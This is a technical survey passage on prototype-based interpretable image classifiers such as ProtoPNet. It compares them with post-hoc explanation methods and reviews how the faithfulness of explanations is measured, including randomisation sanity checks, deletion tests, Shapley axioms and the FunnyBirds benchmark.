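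$$s_{\cos} = \frac{z \cdot p}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert p \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The table draws on the comparisons by Li, Rudolf and colleagues and by Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*.

| Network | Comparison | Prototypes belong to | Main change from ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
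| ProtoTree | Distance | Several classes | A decision tree replaces the weighted sum |
| ProtoPool | Distance | Several classes | Training also learns which classes use which prototypes |
| TesNet | Cosine | One class | Training pushes each class's prototypes towards right angles with one another |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | Cosine | One class | Each prototype is a 3 × 3 arrangement of smaller parts that can shift |
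| PIP-Net | A form of cosine | Several classes | Training uses altered copies of photographs to make prototypes more consistent, and the network can abstain |
| ProtoPNeXt | Cosine in its best versions | One class | Automatic tuning of the original design's settings |
| ProtoPFormer | Distance | One class | A vision transformer is the encoder, with separate prototypes for the whole image and for parts |

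Most of these changes keep the weighted sum, so the same part of the explanation remains exact. ProtoTree instead uses similarity scores to route a photograph through a tree of yes-or-no tests, and the path is the explanation. Because a test can depend on the absence of a part, the path can include reasons like "it does not look like that", which ProtoPNet's third stage is meant to remove. Sharing prototypes between classes gives users fewer to study, but a shared prototype no longer indicates a single species.

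### Accuracy in 2019 and since

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with a plain classifier on each of six backbones, using the same cropped photographs. ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB-200-2011 ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. It was 1.5 and 2.9 points more accurate than the plain classifier with two older VGG backbones, and 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate with the other four. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, about as accurate as some of the best networks then trained on cropped photographs. The combined network still calculates a weighted sum, but with 30 prototypes per species instead of ten.

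Uncropped photographs were harder. Three individual networks scored between 72.7% and 75.7% on them, and 80.8% when combined.

Much of the later improvement seems to come from cosine similarity and better tuning. Willard and colleagues put cosine similarity into the original ProtoPNet and used an automatic search to choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of prototypes, with 12 days of computing for each version. On all six backbones, a cosine network with the search's starting settings beat the best network that used distance. The best cosine network reached 86.4% on uncropped photographs when they selected it on held-out training data, and 87.0% when they picked the highest test score. The second figure is more comparable with results from earlier papers that had no separate validation set.

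That result is also partly due to the backbone, which had already been trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. With the five backbones trained on general photographs, ProtoPNeXt reached between 74% and 81%.

Li, Rudolf and colleagues also found a large advantage for cosine similarity. With a DenseNet-121 backbone, their plain classifier scored 75.5%, cosine prototypes 68.7% and distance-based prototypes only 33.6%. Chen and colleagues had reported 80.2% for ProtoPNet with the same backbone on cropped photographs. Such a large gap suggests that the original design's accuracy depends heavily on how it is trained, so a single poor result is weak evidence against it.

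By 2026, prototype networks could match plain classifiers on this kind of task. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that scores 85.6% on CUB-200-2011, against 84.2% for its plain backbone, a ConvNeXt-Tiny. Across nine backbones and five datasets, OPAL equalled or beat the plain network in 39 of the 45 combinations. However, OPAL's prototypes are fixed axes of the latent space, not encodings of training patches, so unlike ProtoPNet, it does not compare a new bird with a particular earlier one. The pictures shown beside each prototype are patches that score highly on its axis.

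Their figures for older networks seem to come from different backbones, so the table cannot show how much each design contributes. The 79.2% for ProtoPNet matches Chen and colleagues' result with a ResNet-34, and the 82.2% for ProtoTree matches a ResNet-50 result that Willard and colleagues list. Not every recent network scores higher. *Diverse by Design* reports 81.57% with a DenseNet-161 and 2,000 prototypes.

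The highest accuracies come from vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and use attention to exchange information between all of them. In Tomczyk and colleagues' comparison, ProtoPNet on a small transformer scored 82.9% and ProtoPFormer 84.0%, while two designs with larger transformers scored 88.8% and 89.2%. Their own network, IsoPartFormer, scored 90.7% with a transformer the same size as those two designs used, and 91.9% with a much larger one. They designed it to encode each part of the bird without access to the rest of the image, because they found that the other networks' accuracy depends heavily on information from outside the regions shown as explanations.

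## How built-in explanations differ from explanations made after training

ProtoPNet uses its similarity scores to identify a species, so it computes them whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate procedure and can be heat maps, simpler models that imitate the network, synthetic images or training examples.

### Heat maps, surrogates and synthetic images

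Gradient saliency shows which pixels a class's score is most sensitive to. If $S(x)$ is the logit of a class for image $x$, the explanation is the gradient

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The gradient has one number for each pixel, the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly. A heat map displays the largest numbers in the strongest colours.

Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) note in *xAI-CV* that raw gradient maps tend to be noisy. Researchers have developed many variants. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser but smoother map.

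Local surrogate models are simple, readable models that imitate the network near one input. The best-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each and fits a linear model to the results. For a photograph, LIME usually blanks out some patches in each copy. A large positive coefficient for a patch means that copies with the patch tended to score higher than copies without it. Because the coefficients belong to the linear model, they describe the network only as well as that model fits it.

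Activation maximisation creates a new image. It repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise some quantity in the network, such as the logit for a woodpecker. Li and colleagues point out that the resulting images tend to be grey and hard to interpret, so researchers add a penalty $R(x)$ on unnatural images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \big(S(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

Raising $\lambda$ makes the image look more like a bird, but also makes it depend more on the penalty. A realistic beak might appear because the network responds to beaks or because the penalty favours images with beaks.

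### Examples chosen after training

A post-hoc explanation can also consist of training examples, which makes it look much like an explanation from a prototype network. The simplest method finds the new input's nearest neighbours in the latent space. Keane and Kenny trace this method to a 1999 system by Caruana and colleagues that used a neural network to predict deaths from pneumonia. For each new patient, the system compared the network's internal activations with those for every patient in the training set and displayed the closest matches. Deleting the stored patients would not have changed the network's predictions, whereas ProtoPNet cannot make a prediction without its prototypes, because it adds up the input's similarities to them.

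Influence functions, a technique from statistics, choose examples by their effect on training. They estimate how the loss on a new case $z'$ would change if one of the $n$ training examples, $z$, had been missing:

$$\Delta L(z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The two gradients show how the loss on each case responds to the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive result means that $z$ helped, because the loss would have been higher without it. The estimate avoids retraining the network, but it assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, which may not be true of deep networks. An influential example also need not be a close match, and removing a close match may make almost no difference if, for example, the training set contains twenty nearly identical photographs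 of the same bird.

Twin systems pair a network with a separate case-based reasoner that uses the same dataset. The network makes the prediction, and the reasoner finds cases to explain it. The reasoner uses a nearest-neighbour search that weights each feature by an estimate of how much it matters to the network. In Keane and Kenny's example, a network predicts the price of a house from features such as size and location, and the reasoner retrieves similar houses with similar prices.

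The quality of the explanation depends on the weights. A Korean group that built some of the first twin systems, around 1999, tested a measure called sensitivity, which is the average change in the prediction over the training set when one feature is set to zero. This weight is global, meaning it is the same for every input, even if the feature matters only for some. In the mid-2000s, an Irish group calculated local weights, which are separate for each case, by fitting a linear model to the network's predictions for altered copies of that case, as LIME later did. Local weights should follow the network more closely, but Keane and Kenny report that LIME's weights were not appreciably better than popular global ones in their own comparison.

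Twin systems can still help find errors. In one example, a network labelled a handwritten 6 as a 0, and its twin retrieved training images that looked like 6s but had the label 0. Someone could then check those labels, but would need to correct them and retrain the network to establish that they caused the error.

Keane and Kenny found 34 papers describing 21 different true twin systems. Of all the papers they examined, fewer than five adequately tested whether cases helped users understand a model.

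### The case against post-hoc explanations

Li and colleagues object that it may be easy to produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of one prediction, none of them correct. Suppose a network recognises a species by beak length alone, and every long-beaked bird in the available photographs also has a long tail. A surrogate that uses only tail length could then agree with the network on every photograph. "It has a long tail" would be a sensible explanation that fits all the data, but it would be false because the network does not use tail length.

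Cynthia Rudin, who helped create both Li and colleagues' network and ProtoPNet, makes a more general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust any of its explanations. More than 10% of the explanations could be wrong, since a surrogate can match the model's answer for a different reason.

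Rudin's example of this second kind of error is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model could not show which features COMPAS used, though this does not settle whether the scores are fair. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" because they describe trends in the output.

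Her argument that a faithful explanation would equal the model works best against surrogates, which try to reproduce the model's output, and less well against gradient saliency. A gradient is accurate information about the network at one input, even though it could not replace the network.

Rudin objects that saliency maps leave out too much. For one photograph of a dog, she shows a map for the class "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute". The two look almost the same, so they show where the network found its evidence but not why that evidence favours a husky. Researchers often print only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. Prototypes supply some of the missing information because they show what the network compared the region with. But they can also leave out a lot, as the three matches printed for ProtoPNet's woodpecker did.

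### The randomisation test

A saliency map could also look the same whatever the network had learned, which would be a more basic failure. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In the first experiment, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the saliency maps before and after. They started at the output layer and worked down until no learned weights remained. In a separate version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. The largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also tested small networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

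In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them until it got more than 95% of the training images right. It could do this only by memorising the images, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared the new network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not have explained how the scan related to the diagnosis.

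Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the first test, the maps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random.

Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input, and the results for both depended on how they measured similarity. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When they included positive and negative signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

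The outline remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. The background pixels of a handwritten digit have the value 0, so their product is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape shows up even if the network's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from some saliency methods.

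They also showed how a network with random weights can highlight edges. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which filter units are active in the surrounding 3 × 3 area. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is too. It changes at an edge, so the edge stands out even if the filter is untrained.

### Later disputes about the test

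*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes the test depends on the images. The researchers made images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these images. They highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from the ones they produced for a random network. This version of the test therefore gave no reason to prefer either method. Guided backpropagation still fails on the images that Adebayo and colleagues used, but that failure does not show that the method always ignores what a network has learned.

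*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised the version of the test that starts at the output layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites that criticism and treats the test only as a complementary diagnostic. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists several versions now in use: randomising the whole network, single layers, or successive layers in either direction, and a variant that averages results over noisy copies of the input.

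The result of a randomisation test can change considerably depending on which layers are randomised. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a post-hoc method for explaining the distance between two encodings, the same kind of quantity that prototype networks use. In a comparison of a bee with a fly, the correlation between the original and new maps at one layer was 0.02 when randomisation started from the output, −0.18 when it started from the input, and 0.92 when only that layer was randomised.

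The measure of similarity matters just as much. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in map of important patches. After the researchers randomised all the classifier's weights, the top 10% of patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the patch rankings were negatively correlated. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with no negative values. For example, three patches with values of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the same values in reverse order.

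*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a clearer pass for another network that produces its own maps, with low correlations between the maps from before and after randomisation. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. For example, a method that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass easily, because new weights would produce new noise.

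### Replies to the objections

The randomisation test partly addresses Li and colleagues' argument, because it shows that researchers can detect misleading post-hoc methods. Experiments can also help decide between conflicting explanations. In the invented beak example, researchers could lengthen a bird's tail in a photograph without changing its beak. The network's score would stay the same, but the tail surrogate's would change. Other tests delete the pixels that a map marks as important and measure how far the score falls. Researchers can test built-in explanations in similar ways.

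Post-hoc methods also need no retraining. If a hospital already uses an ordinary classifier, a ProtoPNet trained on the same scans would explain its own predictions but not the decisions the hospital has already made.

Rudin would have the hospital replace the classifier. She accepts that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, but thinks the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. She reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Her strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful features. For example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She agrees that deep learning has large advantages on images, and her case there depends on networks such as ProtoPNet.

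Another reply is that built-in explanations also need a separate procedure to turn them into pictures. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) observes that something outside the recognition process usually presents both kinds of explanation to people. The digit network's decoder and ProtoPNet's cropping rule are two such procedures. The survey adds that most research concentrates on the classifier and the features it receives, while work on how the backbone produces those features is at an early stage.

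This reply narrows the difference between the two approaches but does not remove it. ProtoPNet's pictures illustrate scores that determine its prediction, while the cases in a twin system play no part in the network's prediction.

Post-hoc examples may also be meant to give reasons to think an answer is good, which Keane and Kenny distinguish from explaining how the system reached it. Similar houses that sold for similar prices are evidence for a predicted price even if the network never compared them. They mislead only when someone presents them as the network's own reasoning.

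### A network that weights its own concepts

Some networks fall between the two approaches. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They let the weights change with the input and replace the raw features with a small number of learned concepts:

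$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present in the input, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that concept for this input. The explanation is the list of concepts and their weights. Li and colleagues' digit network has the same form if the concepts are its distances to the prototypes and the weights are fixed.

The sum is exact, but that guarantees very little, because a second neural network sets the weights. Suppose $F(x)$ is the output of any classifier and there are five nonzero concepts $h_i(x)$. If the second network sets each weight to $F(x) / (5 h_i(x))$, the five products always add up to $F(x)$, whatever the concepts are. Each concept would then appear to contribute a fifth of the score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, their model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

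Their solution is a penalty that pushes the model to behave like a linear one near each input:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_x^h(x) \big\rVert$$

The first term is the actual gradient of the output. The second is what the gradient would be if the weights stayed fixed while the concepts changed. $J_x^h$ contains the rates at which the concepts change with the input. For example, if there is one concept, with $h(x) = x$ and $\theta(x) = x$, then $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$, the explanation gives the concept a weight of 3, and 3 × 3 correctly gives the output of 9. If the weight stayed fixed, the output would rise at a rate of 3, but it rises at a rate of 6 because the weight grows along with the concept. The penalty is the difference between these rates, which is 3.

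Training minimises this penalty together with the classification error and a reconstruction error, which encourages the concepts to retain information about the input. The concepts have no names, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show what each one means by searching the data after training for the examples that activate it most strongly. For one concept learned from handwritten digits, the examples were mostly 7s, and they interpreted the concept as a diagonal stroke. This step is post-hoc because the network doesn't compare new digits with those 7s. Someone else might also interpret the same examples differently.

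The penalty lowered the network's accuracy on the digits only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting the researchers tried. On the COMPAS data the network reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 it scored 78.56%, which the researchers considered comparable to other networks of its size.

One way to test faithfulness is to set each concept's weight to zero and check whether the predicted probability falls most for the concepts with the highest weights. This is cleaner than blanking out pixels, but it only deletes one term from a known sum. The test therefore mostly checks the arithmetic and does not show whether a concept interpreted as a diagonal stroke, for example, really represents one.

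They also tested stability by searching near each input for the change that altered the explanation most. In one example, adding noise to a digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the post-hoc explanations. Their network's explanations were consistently more stable than those from LIME, gradient saliency and several other methods. The search probably did not favour their network, since they could use gradients to search its explanations but were limited to 40 attempts per search for LIME and 200 for the other methods.

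A faithful explanation can be unstable, though. If a network's gradient changes sharply between two similar images, a faithful gradient map should change too. The penalty limits how the weights vary as the concepts change, but not how much a small change in pixels can alter the concepts.

Most of the calculation remains hidden in the network that sets the weights. In every experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made this network more complex than the encoder that produces the concepts. For CIFAR-10, it had five convolutional layers, compared with two in the encoder. ProtoPNet's last layer uses the same weights for every photograph, which avoids this problem, so its unexplained part is the encoder.

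| Method | What is exact | What is approximated | What is left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | The rate at which the class's score changes with each pixel | The effect of any larger change to the image | What the network does with the highlighted pixels |
| Twin systems | The retrieved cases are real ones from the network's dataset | The importance of each feature to the network | How the network reached its answer without those cases |
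| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network | The score is the sum of the concepts multiplied by their weights | The effect of changing a concept, and its meaning as shown by examples | How the network calculates the concepts and sets their weights |
| ProtoPNet | Each class's score is a weighted sum of similarity scores, and each prototype equals the encoding of a training patch | Which pixels correspond to the prototype and to the match | How the encoder turns pixels into latent patches, and so why two patches are close |

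## How faithfulness is measured

ProtoPNet's final sum is exact, so it needs no testing. The pictures, the highlighted regions and the short list of matches do need testing, but researchers have no correct explanation to compare them with, so they rely on indirect evidence. The randomisation test changes the network's weights, while most other tests change the image and record how the network responds.

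### Deletion tests

A deletion test starts with a ranking of pixels by importance. The experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels first, usually by overwriting them with a fixed colour, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) expresses this as the average fall over $T$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(t)})\big)$$

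Here $f(x^{(0)})$ is the output for the intact image and $f(x^{(t)})$ is the output after $t$ removals.

Suppose an image has four pixels, each with the value 1, and the network's score is $4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$, which is 10. Removing a pixel sets it to 0. If the pixels are removed from most to least important, the score has fallen by 4, 7, 9 and 10 after the four steps, so the AOPC is 7.5. In the reverse order, the drops are 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the AOPC is 5. Random orders average 6.25. Even the worst ranking gets a positive AOPC, so the result means little unless it is compared with the AOPC of other rankings of the same images.

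The experimenter also has to choose which output to measure, which in a prototype network could be a class's logit or the match with a single prototype. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) uses the squared distance between a prototype and the training image it came from. This distance starts at zero and grows as relevant pixels are removed, so better maps get more negative values. Measuring it tests whether a map shows where the match came from. To test whether the map accounts for the class, the experimenter would measure the logit instead.

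Deletion tests can mislead when features are redundant. If either of two white wing bars is enough for a network to recognise a species, removing one changes nothing, so a map that ranks that bar as most important gets no credit for that deletion. ProtoPNet is prone to this problem because it keeps only the highest of the 49 patch scores for each prototype. If the experimenter blanks out the best-matching patch, the score falls only to that of the second-best patch.

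A more general objection is that damaged images are unlike anything in the training data, and Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, warn that networks can behave unexpectedly on them. If a woodpecker's score falls when a grey square covers its head, the network may have relied on the head, or it may be reacting to the square. The replacement colour matters too, since black pixels painted over a crow remove very little. Some researchers fill the gap with generated content, and others add similarly altered examples to the training data. Hesse and colleagues argue that neither makes the test images match the training images exactly.

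### Axioms and Shapley values

Another approach is to set out rules, or axioms, that an attribution map must obey. Wolf and colleagues take theirs from earlier work:

- **Sensitivity:** if changing a feature changes the prediction, its attribution is not zero.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for a baseline, such as a blank image.
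- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the prediction has an attribution of zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the prediction, they have equal attributions.

Wolf and colleagues call a method faithful only if it satisfies every axiom. This is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

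Shapley values satisfy all five. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For images, the features are the players and the output is the winnings. If $P$ is the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

where $f(S)$ is the output when baseline values replace every feature outside $S$. The formula averages the effect of adding the feature over all the orders in which the features could appear.

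Suppose a prototype's similarity score is 6 when a bird's head and wing are both visible, 5 with only the head, 4 with only the wing and 1 with neither. Adding the head raises the score by 4 if the wing is hidden and by 2 if it is visible. With two features, each case has a weight of ½, so the head's Shapley value is 3. Adding the wing raises the score by 3 if the head is hidden and by 1 if it is visible, so the wing's value is 2. The two values add up to 5, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither, as completeness requires.

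Hiding one feature at a time would give a different result. Hiding only the head lowers the score by 2 and hiding only the wing lowers it by 1, for a total of 3. This total is smaller than the features' combined effect because each partly makes up for the loss of the other.

Every extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. Wolf and colleagues approximate them with DASP, which represents all the subsets of a given size by a probability distribution and passes its mean and variance through the network. The approximate values may not satisfy the axioms exactly. Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline, and calculating them requires partly hidden images that are as unnatural as those in a deletion test.

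Wolf and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's heat maps violate completeness, dummy and sensitivity, partly because the 95th-percentile threshold discards pixels that may have affected the match. They also object that the logarithm in the similarity score breaks linearity. That is true if the features are the distances, but the last layer is still linear in the similarity scores, which are the numbers users see.

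Their list includes a sixth axiom, implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for any two models that give the same output for every input. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an explanation should reflect the model's reasoning process. If an ordinary classifier gave the same class scores as a ProtoPNet for every possible photograph, the two would have to get identical attribution maps for each class, although only the ProtoPNet compares the photograph with prototypes. Maps that satisfy this axiom describe how the output depends on the pixels, but they cannot show whether the model used a prototype to calculate it.

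### Synthetic birds with removable parts

Hesse and colleagues avoided damaged images by building a dataset in which missing parts are normal. FunnyBirds contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 cartoon bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings on a shared body. They removed random parts from images in half of the training set, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. When the remaining parts fitted several species, Hesse and colleagues accepted all of those species as correct.

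They scored explanations on three properties from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness** combines several checks. Keeping only the parts that the explanation marks as important should preserve the predicted species, and removing those parts should change it. The marked parts should also be enough to identify the species. An explanation loses points for marking parts that make little difference.
- **Correctness** is their term for faithfulness. They removed one part at a time and compared the resulting falls in the class's score with the importance that the explanation gave each part. They then rescaled the rank correlation $\rho$ to $(1+\rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no correlation.
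- **Contrastivity** uses two wrong species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. The explanation for each species should highlight the pair that it shares. Guessing would score about 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues compared 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including ProtoPNet. The table shows four of them. BagNet classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so its explanation is also built in. The other three combinations in the table use a ResNet-50 backbone.

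| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

ProtoPNet had the lowest correctness and contrastivity, apart from methods that received zero because the measure did not apply to them. Its correctness of 0.24 corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52, so the parts that its explanation rated as more important tended to matter less. BagNet, whose explanations are also built in, had the highest mean score of the 24 methods, so the results do not count against built-in explanations in general.

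The score depends on how Hesse and colleagues used prototypes to rank parts. They multiplied each prototype's similarity score by its weight, assigned the product to everything inside the highlighted rectangle, and added up these values across the rectangles for the class. If a rectangle contains both a beak and a tail, both get credit, even if only the beak produced the match. The low score is strong evidence that the rectangles are a poor guide to which parts matter, but it doesn't show that the products are wrong, since the network itself adds up those products.

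Other checks also suggest that the problem lies in the rectangles. Of 1,000 patches that Hesse and colleagues examined in test images, 26.3% touched none of the five parts and 18.5% contained four or five of them. Yet removing objects from the background almost never lowered the class's score by 5% or more. The network seems not to have relied on background objects, even though its explanations often missed the parts that distinguish the species. Some of the patches that touched no part may have been on the bird's body, which is the same for every species and does not count as a part.

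Large rectangles also help to explain ProtoPNet's fairly high completeness score. ProtoPNet scored over 0.9 on the checks that keep or remove the marked parts, but only 0.58 on the check for marking unimportant ones. If the rectangles together cover most of the bird, keeping only the marked parts leaves the bird almost whole, so the prediction unsurprisingly stays the same.

Only 510 of the 1,000 patches shared a part with the prototype they matched. Hesse and colleagues assume that the other matches would make no sense to a person, because a beak does not look like a wing. They consider this reasonable for cartoon birds but debatable for real photographs.

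To measure correctness in FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues assume that each part contributes separately to the network's output, which they acknowledge need not be true of a real network. They also warn that comparisons between different types of explanation are not completely fair. Their results for ProtoPNet come from one network trained with the original settings, although the design is sensitive to how it is trained.

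The ranking of the post-hoc methods changed with the backbone. Integrated gradients clearly outperformed Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but Grad-CAM scored slightly higher on the older VGG16, with a mean of 0.86 against 0.85. A single ranking of explanation methods is therefore unlikely to hold for every network.

### Twelve properties and 22 measures

*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) reviews earlier evaluations of part-prototype networks using twelve properties of explanations, called Co-12: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability. Correctness corresponds to faithfulness. Coherence, which concerns how reasonable an explanation seems to a person, is closer to plausibility. An explanation could therefore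 do well on much of the list without being faithful.

Human studies address a different part of the list. For example, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to assess how interpretable several of these networks are to people.

The field still has no standard evaluation, and Elhadri and colleagues list this among its open problems. Their survey includes 45 methods papers but only three analysis papers.

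The broadest comparison so far is *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025), which applied 22 measures, 13 of them new, to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. The four datasets were CUB-200-2011, photographs of 196 car models, animal photographs whose backgrounds differ between training and testing, and a dataset in which the network had to name an animal's visible attributes.

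Their measures cover five of the twelve properties, and correctness is not one of them. The closest is output-completeness, which they tested only on CUB-200-2011. They drew a rectangle around the pixels that a heat map marked as most relevant to a prototype, added random noise to everything outside it and measured the relative change in the similarity score:

$$\text{PSC} = \frac{|s(x) - s(\bar{x})|}{s(x)}$$

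Here $s(x)$ is the score for the original image and $s(\bar{x})$ is the score for the noisy one. A fall from 4.0 to 3.5 is a change of 12.5%. If the rectangle contains everything that produced the match, the change should be small. Other measures record whether the best match moves to another grid position and whether the heat map changes. Some of these come from an earlier benchmark for misplaced highlights.

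Schlinge and colleagues report that the heat maps fitted PIP-Net best, ProtoPNet second best and ProtoPool least well. They made these maps with prototypical relevance propagation, which traces a similarity score back through the layers to the pixels, instead of ProtoPNet's usual enlargement of the 7 × 7 grid. The results therefore provide little evidence about the pictures that ProtoPNet normally shows.

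PIP-Net may also have had an advantage unrelated to its heat maps. It is trained to give the same prototypes to altered copies of a photograph, and it was the most stable network when Schlinge and colleagues changed the colours, blurred the image and added noise everywhere. A network that barely reacts to noise would do well on output-completeness even if the rectangle were in a random place. Putting the same noise inside the rectangle would help to show whether PIP-Net's result came from its heat maps or its stability, because the score should then change much more if the rectangle is in the right place.

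For compactness, the researchers give exact figures. The table shows averages over four training runs on CUB-200-2011.

| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| Prototypes in use | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| Prototypes active per photograph | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Share of last-layer weights that are zero | 99.3% | 96.0% | 99.3% |
| Negative weights for each positive one | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0 |

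A prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score for that photograph. ProtoPNet has 400,000 weights in its last layer, so if 0.7% of them are not zero, each species uses about 14 prototypes on average, about the same as in PIP-Net. Most of ProtoPNet's 1,348 active prototypes therefore have no effect on the score of any one species. Counting all of them makes ProtoPNet's explanations look about 20 times as long as PIP-Net's.

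The negative weights are a more serious problem for the short explanation, which leaves them out. ProtoPNet had about one negative weight for every four positive ones, even though Schlinge and colleagues started these weights at zero instead of −0.5. On the animal attributes, it had almost as many negative weights as positive ones. However, the measure is a count of the weights and doesn't reflect their size.

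### Where the measures disagree

Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net is the most interpretable of the three networks, but some of their results conflict with that conclusion. In the contrastivity results, PIP-Net's prototypes almost always responded to different places in a photograph, which the researchers take as a sign that each prototype represents a distinct part. But when they compared the highlighted regions with labelled bird parts across the test set, consistency was low for all three networks and only slightly higher for PIP-Net. Two prototypes can respond to different places in every photograph even if each one switches between heads, wings and feet across photographs.

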